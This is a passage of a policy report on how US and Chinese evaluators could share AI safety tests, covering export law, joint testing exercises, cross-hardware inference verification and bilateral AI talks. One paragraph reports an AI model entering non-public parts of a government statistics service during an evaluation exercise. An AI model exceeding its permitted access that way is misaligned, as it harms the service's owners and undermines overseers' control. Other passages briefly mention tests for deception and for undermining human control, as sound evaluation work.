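China's proposed export rules also favour publication. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that new open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences or similar treatment (Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). Concordia AI concluded that the rules would not end open-weight releases.

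The draft could make hacking tests harder to share, depending on its final wording. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A list of questions probably falls under neither category. But a hacking evaluation also includes the agent program that helps the model find flaws, and a good agent program might count as restricted technology.

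The draft treats using a model differently from receiving a copy of it. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts exports of models with more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0, at 1.6 trillion, are below that limit. The spokesperson said that offering even a restricted model through an API would not count as exporting its technology, but installing it on computers abroad would. A foreign evaluator could therefore test such a model only by exchanging text with it, while the developer would need a licence to send unpublished weights for white-box testing.

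The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register the listed technologies before transferring them abroad or licensing them for use there, naming the recipient, country and purpose. The announcement doesn't specify how this applies to two laboratories that exchange test code for free, so a Chinese evaluator would be wise to ask the ministry first.

Older Chinese rules are stricter about software flaws. Article 9 of the 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products forbids sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't send CAISI a hacking test built on undisclosed flaws. It could send one built on published flaws, but would still have to consider the new export rules.

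The Data Security Law, also from 2021, restricts exports of "important data", which the government defines loosely as data that could harm national security or the public interest. Under looser rules from March 2024, companies don't have to request a security review for important data unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data is important. Ordinary test questions should be fine under these rules, but records of real attacks on Chinese infrastructure might not be. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI. The clause supports research and calls for better risk assessment, but has no detailed rules on sharing tests.

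### Standards and what counts as safe

The United States and China both take part in the international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, so two laboratories could follow it and still run different hacking tests. The committee is also working on standards for testing AI systems, which could help evaluators describe their methods in the same terms. None of this work sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

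AILuminate is closer to a shared test. Its prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and weapons of mass destruction, and it grades chatbots on how often they give unacceptable answers. In 2025 MLCommons and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released a trial version in Chinese. Such a test would be useful for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't measure how capable a model is at hacking or weapons work.

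China's main document on AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It covers risks within AI systems, risks from their use, and wider effects on society. The preface contains two warnings that few American safety researchers would object to: AI is making cyberattacks more automated, and self-improving AI might develop beyond human control.

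Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 of the framework was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Version 2.0 has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on where and how widely people use an AI system and how intelligent it is. CAISI's scores measure a model's ability, so they can't be converted directly into these levels.

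Evaluators in the two countries agree most about severe dangers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, capability tests typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous AI research. Some also look for deception and attempts to undermine human control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Chinese platform that tracks hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI also found that Chinese evaluation papers were paying more attention to such risks than earlier work, which concentrated on toxicity, bias and forbidden content.

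Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its work on these dangers in English. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) presents the latest version of the lab's assessment. The underlying framework describes each threat by where people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes it possible. American evaluators could use these descriptions to write their own questions.

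The definitions differ mainly on political content. TC260's 2024 requirements for public AI services list 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert state power. Companies need at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 that it should *not* refuse, including questions about China's political system and history. The model may refuse at most 5% of this second set, so it can't pass simply by avoiding politics.

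CAISI, on the other hand, measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Communist Party's talking points, and treated agreement as a problem. The same answer could pass the Chinese test and count against the model in the American one. Better translation or shared software can't fix that, because the evaluators want different answers. Much of the rest of TC260's list covers less controversial risks, such as discrimination, privacy violations and the promotion of terrorism. An overall safety score that mixes political content with these risks is a poor basis for comparing the two countries' models, and separate scores for each risk would be much more useful.

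### What can be shared now

The main obstacles here are secrecy, law and politics, and hardware plays only a small part.

| Item | Can it be shared? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Published harnesses and scorers | Now | Versions and settings must match |
| Public benchmarks, with answers for each question | Now | Developers can train on them |
| Server settings and software versions | Now, if the operator agrees | Company secrets |
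| Definitions of severe dangers and ways of reporting scores | Now | Agreement on wording |
| Private tests of hacking, biology and chemistry | As methods only | Leaks, misuse and export law |
| Political-content tests | As methods only | No agreement on the right answers |
| Weapons answer keys, undisclosed flaws and unpublished attack tools | Not at all | Danger of misuse, and law in both countries |

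If two laboratories share only their method, their private tests may not measure the same thing. They could check this without exchanging any questions by running their tests on the same pair of open-weight models. They would then compare the ratio of the two models' odds of success, which CAISI's statistical model predicts will stay the same however hard the tasks are.

Suppose the first model solves 50% of tasks on the American test and the second solves 25%. Their odds of success are 1 and 1/3, so the ratio is 3. On the harder Chinese test they solve 25% and 10%, so their odds are 1/3 and 1/9 and the ratio is again 3. Both tests therefore show the same gap between the models. If the Chinese test gave a ratio of 10, the laboratories would have good reason to think the tests measured different abilities, or that one of the models had been exposed to some of the questions. This calculation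 assumes that the tasks within each test are about equally hard, so real tests would need CAISI's full statistical method and more than two models.

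## How could a joint test be run and checked on separate hardware?

Two laboratories that share a test still have to show each other that they ran it on the same model in the same way. Government institutes outside China have practised this since 2024. In their first exercise, the way a program read the model's answers changed one score by more than the reported effect of switching chips in most published comparisons.

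### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models, has run three joint exercises.

| | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and the UK, with reruns by Japan and Australia | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two for each half, unnamed |
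| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking | Agent tasks in nine languages, hacking |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot exercise. On GSM8K, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%, although all three had given it eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and allowed answers of different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. That 6.3-point correction is three times the largest gap between DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend and DeepSeek's official service in the comparison of 16 tests.

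On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 82.7 with the US prompt, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with the UK's. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. Each score is valid for the prompt used, but two laboratories that want to compare chips have to use the same prompt.

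In the second exercise, Singapore tested two open-weight models in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. The automatic grader was a bigger problem. Human reviewers judged 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, but the grader caught only 41 of those. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30.

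Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different systems to see whether the system affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) mentions these reruns but gives no figure for the effect. It also reports that the members agreed on all the prompts for the hacking tests before they started, which made the review faster than in the pilot.

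The Network published its third exercise to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. This time the participants tested agents, and translation caused new faults. A tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. The two grading models disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the fraud and data-leak tasks.

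In the hacking half of the exercise, three institutes first ran the same baseline tests to check that their set-ups matched, then each varied some of the settings (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). A higher temperature lowered one model's success rate, while changing the prompts or removing a tool had no significant effect. But on one benchmark, removing the Python tool increased one model's token use 13-fold and the other's 120-fold. Under a tight token limit, a model without the tool could therefore have seemed less capable than it was.

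Repeated attempts also gave different results. In ten attempts at each of Intercode's 79 hacking tasks, one model had a mix of successes and failures on 57% of the tasks, and a second model did on 49%. If two laboratories each ran such a task once, their results would often differ even on identical machines. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per task may be a reasonable minimum.

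China is not among the Network's ten members, which UK AISI lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. No Chinese institute is listed as a contributor to the three exercises, even though two of them included tests in Mandarin. None of the exercises was designed to compare chips from different makers.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network changed its mandate and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Some members also test in pairs, which is closer to what a US–China test would look like. For example, Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test by South Korea and Singapore of whether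 agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks.

### A procedure for two stacks

Parts of these exercises could be combined into a procedure for one laboratory with Nvidia chips and another with Ascend chips.

| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on a hash of the weights | Routine for software downloads, but a proposal for joint tests |
| 2. Fix the prompt format, settings and precision | The 2025 exercises fixed prompts and settings; fixing precision across different makers' chips is a proposal |
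| 3. Set the largest acceptable difference | The institutes discussed registering their plans in advance in 2024; a numerical limit is a proposal |
| 4. Run an anchor benchmark on both stacks | The baseline runs of July 2025, and CAISI's GPQA-Diamond check |
| 5. Run the main test on the same items | All three exercises |
| 6. Exchange full transcripts | The 2024 exercise |
| 7. Rerun disagreements on a third machine | A proposal; the reruns by Japan and Australia come closest |

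A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, so two laboratories can confirm that they have the same weights by comparing hashes. They should also hash the chat template and the file that defines the model's tokens, because a difference in either changes the model's input.

Converting the weights changes their hash, so if the Ascend laboratory has to use a W8A8 version, it should publish either the converted file or the exact recipe and sample data used for the conversion. Choosing a model that both chips can run in the same format would be simpler. A small model in BF16 would work, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash might work on the Ascend 950DT.

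For the second step, the laboratories could exchange the exact list of tokens the model receives for each question. This would reveal any difference in the template and any date that one server had inserted automatically.

The third machine in the last step should use neither side's type of chip, or it will tend to round numbers the way one side's chips do. An ordinary processor could handle a few dozen disputed questions with short answers. The laboratories should run each question several times, since an answer that flipped once may flip again by chance. They should use these reruns to look for a cause, not to change the original scores, because correcting only the disputed answers would miss questions on which both machines had made the same mistake.

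A more direct way to investigate a disagreement is for both laboratories to feed the same finished transcript into the model and record the probability it gives to each token. Because the transcript is fixed, neither machine chooses the next word, so a tiny rounding difference can't grow into a different answer. If both machines are working correctly, the probabilities should differ only slightly throughout. If the gap suddenly becomes large at one token, engineers know where to start looking for a fault.

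### How close the anchor scores must be

Suppose the anchor benchmark has 1,000 items, and 8% of the verdicts differ between the two stacks. The standard error of the difference in scores is √(0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.8 points.

Suppose the laboratories have also agreed that the stacks may differ by at most 3 points. To pass, the observed gap plus the margin must stay below that limit:

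- A gap of 1 point passes, because 1 + 1.8 = 2.8.
- A gap of 1.5 points fails, because 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3.

Failing doesn't prove that the stacks differ by more than 3 points. It means that the test was too imprecise to rule this out.

A more familiar rule, which passes any gap that is not statistically significant, makes small tests easier to pass. A benchmark with 30 questions has such a wide margin that almost any gap would pass, including one caused by a serious fault. The 1.5-point gap would pass under this rule because it is smaller than the 1.8-point margin.

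The stricter rule requires a fairly large benchmark. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so with 8% of verdicts flipping, its margin of error would be about 3.9 points, and even two stacks with identical scores would fail a 3-point limit. With 1,000 items, two stacks with no real difference would still fail about one time in six, because chance alone can push the observed gap above 1.2 points. With about 1,400 items, they would fail about one time in twenty. The laboratories could also run each item several times and compare the averages, which reduces the flipping caused by random sampling.

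The 3-point limit is a judgement, and it should depend on what the main test is used for. It is too loose if the model's hacking score is one point below a threshold that triggers safeguards. The anchor should also resemble the main test, so a hacking test needs an anchor of agentic tasks, each attempted several times.

### Checking which model produced a transcript

Matching scores don't prove that both laboratories ran the stated model. One might have loaded an older version by mistake, or might be hiding something. If the model is open-weight, the other laboratory can check.

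Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a method for customers who rent a model from a company they have no reason to trust. It works as follows:

1. While the model writes its answer, the laboratory running it takes the output of the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this output is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. It keeps the 128 numbers furthest from zero, along with their positions in the list. Rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones.
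3. It packs them into the coefficients of a polynomial. The resulting record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the full output for all 32.
4. The checking laboratory feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than writing the answer again.
5. It compares its own numbers with the recorded ones. A BF16 number consists mainly of an *exponent*, which gives its rough size, and a *mantissa*, which gives its digits. The run fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas of the remaining numbers differ by more than 10 units on average, or by a median of more than 8.

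Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring how much honest runs differ. They used two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the RTX 4090, and several programs for the model's attention calculations.

| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on A100 and 4090 chips | At most 20 |
| Same model with different attention programs | At most 28 |
| TOPLOC's limit | 38 |
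| Same model with a hidden change to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no mistakes in these tests. Its main weakness for a US–China test is in detecting differences in numerical precision. Ong and colleagues could tell an FP8 run from a BF16 run in preliminary experiments, but the margin was small, and they think this may be reliable only when both sides use the same device and attention program. Small prompt edits and light fine-tuning are also harder to detect. Both chips came from Nvidia, so these results don't show whether 38 would be the right limit between Nvidia and Ascend.

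### Using the transcript itself

A later method needs no record of the model's internal activity. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have both sides use the same *seed*, a number that determines all the random choices. A serving engine usually picks a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

With the same seed, the checking laboratory can recreate the noise and work out which token it would have picked. In honest runs, the two sides agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the checker calculates how far the reported token's total falls below that of its own choice. It then averages this shortfall over many tokens and compares the average with the range found in honest runs. About 300 tokens were enough to detect that a model had been converted to 4 bits, but subtler changes took thousands.

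Karvonen and colleagues also have a version that uses the model's internal activity and compresses it more efficiently than TOPLOC does. It detected the 4-bit conversion from two tokens. In a harder test, the provider had an A100, and the checker had an H200 and had to detect that the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits. Their version needed 7.25 bytes per token to do this reliably, while TOPLOC needed 32.

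### Why different chips need looser limits

The allowed difference between runs has to be larger than the differences between honest runs, or the check will reject honest laboratories. It also has to be smaller than the differences the check is meant to catch. When honest runs vary more, the limit has to rise, and the check misses more small changes.

Karvonen and colleagues saw this happen with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. When both sides used the same H200 set-up, the check could detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of the agreed 1.0. When the honest runs also included A100 chips, it could no longer do so reliably. Changing the software had a larger effect. Honest runs that used a different library on the same type of chip differed about as much as runs with the working memory compressed to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from the honest variation in their main results.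 An American and a Chinese laboratory would have to agree on which software differences to count as honest variation.

Suppose honest Nvidia and Ascend runs differed in up to 50 of TOPLOC's 128 exponents. (This number is invented. Nobody seems to have measured the real one.) A limit of 38 would reject some honest Ascend runs. Raising it to 55 would let them pass and still catch the altered prompts in the table, but by a much smaller margin.

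The nearest published example, *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026), compares the output of a small chip for edge devices with a full-precision reference. The outputs are *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The median similarity was 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a checker would have to accept similarities as low as 0.784 to pass 99.9% of honest results. The tolerance has to be this wide because the chip calculates with fewer bits, not because it is faulty. These figures can't be applied to a language model's answers, because embeddings aren't generated text, but they suggest that agreeing on numerical precision matters at least as much as the choice of chip.

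Setting a separate error limit for each operator in the calculation can keep the limits tight. *TAO* (2025) measures each operator's normal error across different inputs and hardware. If two runs disagree, it traces the difference to a single operator. An accurate operator can then keep a strict limit even if another varies a lot between chips.

### Exact checks

Another approach avoids tolerances by reproducing the other machine's rounding exactly. For *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how particular Nvidia chips round. For one type of layer in Qwen3-4B, the program's output matched that of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 in every bit. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had agreements between rival countries in mind.

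To make this possible, the laboratory running the model must record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format it used
- how it split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in each batch

The checker needs to recompute only a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the checker tests *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

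1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could do the work.

In a US–China test, this method could let an American laboratory check a Huawei run without owning a Huawei chip. But somebody would first have to measure how Ascend's matrix units round and how its kernels order their additions. Researchers have measured rounding on Nvidia's chips and some of AMD's. Cankaya expects the method to work on other hardware, but tested it only on Nvidia's. The method covers only inference, so it can't yet verify a fine-tuning run.

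Without such a program, an exact match normally requires the same type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for verifiable AI services, treats the chip's architecture as one of the inputs that determine the output, alongside the model, prompt and seed.

Mathematical proofs could let a checker verify a test without running the model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one computer ran an integer version of Llama-2-70B and produced a proof covering a random sample of the calculation. Another computer checked the proof in 46 seconds without access to the weights. This would be ideal for a closed model, but running and proving a single inference took about 13.9 hours. At that speed, one machine would need more than a year and a half for 1,000 test questions.

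No public study appears to have tried any of these checks between an Nvidia chip and an Ascend chip. A laboratory with one server of each kind could cheaply run a first experiment by repeating the work of Ong and colleagues on a small BF16 model, since they compared chips using only 400 prompts and 512-token answers. The result would show how much outputs differ when both sides run the test honestly, which two governments would need to know before they could agree on how much difference to allow.

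### Signed reports from the hardware

With *attestation*, the hardware itself reports what it is running. A chip that supports it contains a secret key from its manufacturer. The checker sends the machine a random number. The machine hashes the software it has loaded, and the chip signs the hash and the random number together. The checker uses the manufacturer's public certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support this.

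If the software also hashes the weights when it loads them, the report can show which model ran. Unlike TOPLOC, this method doesn't require the two sides to agree on a tolerance for numerical differences. It also doesn't require the checker to have a copy of the model, so it could help a Chinese laboratory test a closed American model.

This system depends on trusting the manufacturer. Whoever controls the manufacturer's keys could produce a valid signature for a false report, and a flaw in the chip could have the same effect. An American checker would have to trust Huawei, a Chinese checker would have to trust Nvidia, and each would have to believe that the other government hadn't pressured the company. Huawei is on the US Entity List, so American officials seem unlikely to accept its signature as sufficient evidence about a dangerous model.

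Signed reports would still help catch honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong version of a model. For anything more serious, recomputing a sample of the answers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's keys. Cankaya also mentions growing interest in network taps, devices that record everything entering and leaving a server. A tap that both sides had inspected, combined with recomputation, could show that the recorded answers were the ones the server had sent.

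### Three places to run the test

| Arrangement | What it reveals | What each side must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each side tests at home | Test items, settings and transcripts, to the other laboratory | That the other side reports all its runs; for open weights, it can check the model |
| A neutral host runs everything | Private tests and any private weights, to the host | The host's security, skill and neutrality |
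| The tester uses the developer's web interface | Every prompt, to the developer; only text, to the tester | That the interface serves the stated model, under normal conditions |

Testing at home suits open-weight models and public test items, because neither side has to reveal anything valuable and each can recompute a sample of the other's answers. It is also the only one of the three arrangements that always tests both countries' own stacks. It doesn't work well for private hacking or biology tests, because the other side needs to see the questions to check the answers.

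A neutral host could keep those questions secret from both sides. The July 2025 exercise is a partial precedent. Singapore ran the main fraud and data-leak tests, and institutes in other countries annotated the results. But those countries were already cooperating, and most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, whereas a host for a US–China test would hold material that both governments consider sensitive.

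The host would also need both Nvidia and Ascend machines if the test was meant to compare them. Singapore is one of the five countries covered by the new US rule on renting chips to Chinese users, so letting a Chinese laboratory use an Nvidia machine there might require an American licence. Sending unpublished weights to the host could require an export licence from the developer's own government, which makes a neutral host more practical for private tests of open models than for tests of closed ones.

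A web interface is the only realistic option for most closed models, though the tester has to trust that its account gets the normal model. If the weights are public, the tester can check this by asking questions at temperature 0 and replaying the answers on its own copy of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did with several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

For a closed model, the developer could publish a hash of the weights before the test. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it commits the developer to one file. An inspector both sides accept could later visit the developer, check the file there against the hash and replay a random sample of the transcripts. The other country would then have to trust the inspector, but it wouldn't have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

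## Where does US–China cooperation on testing stand?

American and Chinese officials now have a forum where they could arrange a joint test, but neither government has announced one. So far they have agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. In November the US side said it also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

### From Geneva to Beijing

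The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US treated the Geneva talks as a specialised channel for managing risk.

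Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges that the 2024 Geneva talks on AI had modest results. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It adds that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US president, mainly because of how it was staffed.

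Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented this as a duty of the two leading AI powers, Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he didn't think there would be any talks if China were ahead in the technology, Lawder reported for Reuters.

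Expectations for the first meeting were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Even that would help evaluators, since the two governments can't compare their tests of frontier models until they agree on which models qualify.

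### The September agreement

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He said afterwards that the US had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

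Bessent wanted the two governments to reach a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and hackers who don't work for any state, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, which must mean the first of the new series, since officials had already met in Geneva.

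Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the administration's public stance didn't match its private diplomacy.

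Both governments published their accounts of the outcome on 26 September, Beijing time. The table draws on three news reports on these accounts: Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

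| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A channel between the two governments for SI incidents | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two versions describe the same forum. The White House said that both sides had agreed on the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". The name itself matters little, but the disagreement suggests that officials will have to check shared definitions line by line in both languages, including any definition of a dangerous capability.

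Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Safety tests can themselves cause such failures. OpenAI said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the incident was a test gone wrong or an American intrusion.

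The channel could also carry test results, although neither government has proposed this. If a warning concerned rare behaviour, a laboratory that repeated the test might by chance not see the behaviour and dismiss the warning. A useful warning would therefore include the transcripts, the settings and the number of runs. If the model were closed, the country receiving the warning could repeat the test only with the developer's help.

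### Bessent's speech on testing

Bessent raised testing in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to the prepared text, he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also listed human control of the technology and the incident channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the testing line, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the same passage from the Treasury's released text.

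Exchanging best practices is a smaller commitment than a joint test, because two governments can describe what they do without running the same test, opening a model to each other or accepting each other's results. Bessent was also speaking about what he expected, and no Chinese official seems to have said the same publicly. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the September agreement did not list pre-release checks or human authority over important decisions as areas of work.

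Chinese reports on the speech differed in whether they mentioned model testing. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, the Xinhua reporters Shi and Liu (2026) mentioned the new dialogue and its purpose, but not testing. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says Bessent hoped to exchange norms for testing large models. Readers in China could therefore learn of the idea. Xinhua's omission may just reflect the length of the article and isn't evidence of a refusal.

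An exchange about pre-release testing would fill a gap, because CAISI usually can't test a Chinese model until its weights are public. If the two governments had already agreed on how to describe such tests when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 in August, Chinese officials could have told American officials what the company was checking and roughly what it had found, without sending them the weights.

### What happened in Shenzhen

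Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

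After returning to the United States, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

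It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. The leaders discussed AI and Bessent was in Shenzhen with them, so officials may have treated the summit as the promised exchange, or met separately without announcing it. The published accounts of the trip don't describe a separate session or report any exchange of testing methods. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

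Who staffs the talks will affect how much any session can do for testing. Bessent and He are both economic officials. CAISI, which runs the American tests, belongs to the Commerce Department, and China's testing expertise is spread across several institutes. Ministers can approve an exchange of methods, but the people who write scorers and read transcripts would have to carry it out.

### Contacts outside the dialogue

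Researchers from the two countries have also been meeting without their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in 2023 and have included Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, both winners of the Turing Award. Participants who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed limits for all AI systems, such as a ban on copying themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, participants called for research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims.

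Participants in such meetings can agree on ideas that officials later adopt, but they can't order a laboratory to hand over a model or promise that a government will accept a result. The meetings work best on questions that participants can settle with their own expertise, such as how to report a test.

Chinese scholars have suggested similar work for the official dialogue. *China US launch AI dialogue*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic. She recommends narrow topics where both countries face the same risk, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, agreement on terms, and joint or parallel exercises. Parallel exercises may be the most practical of these, because two laboratories can each run the same exercise without letting the other in. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI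 Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Xiao, who is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

CAISI has no exact counterpart in China. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. An American agency would have to choose which of them to work with, and the choice has legal consequences because the Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List.

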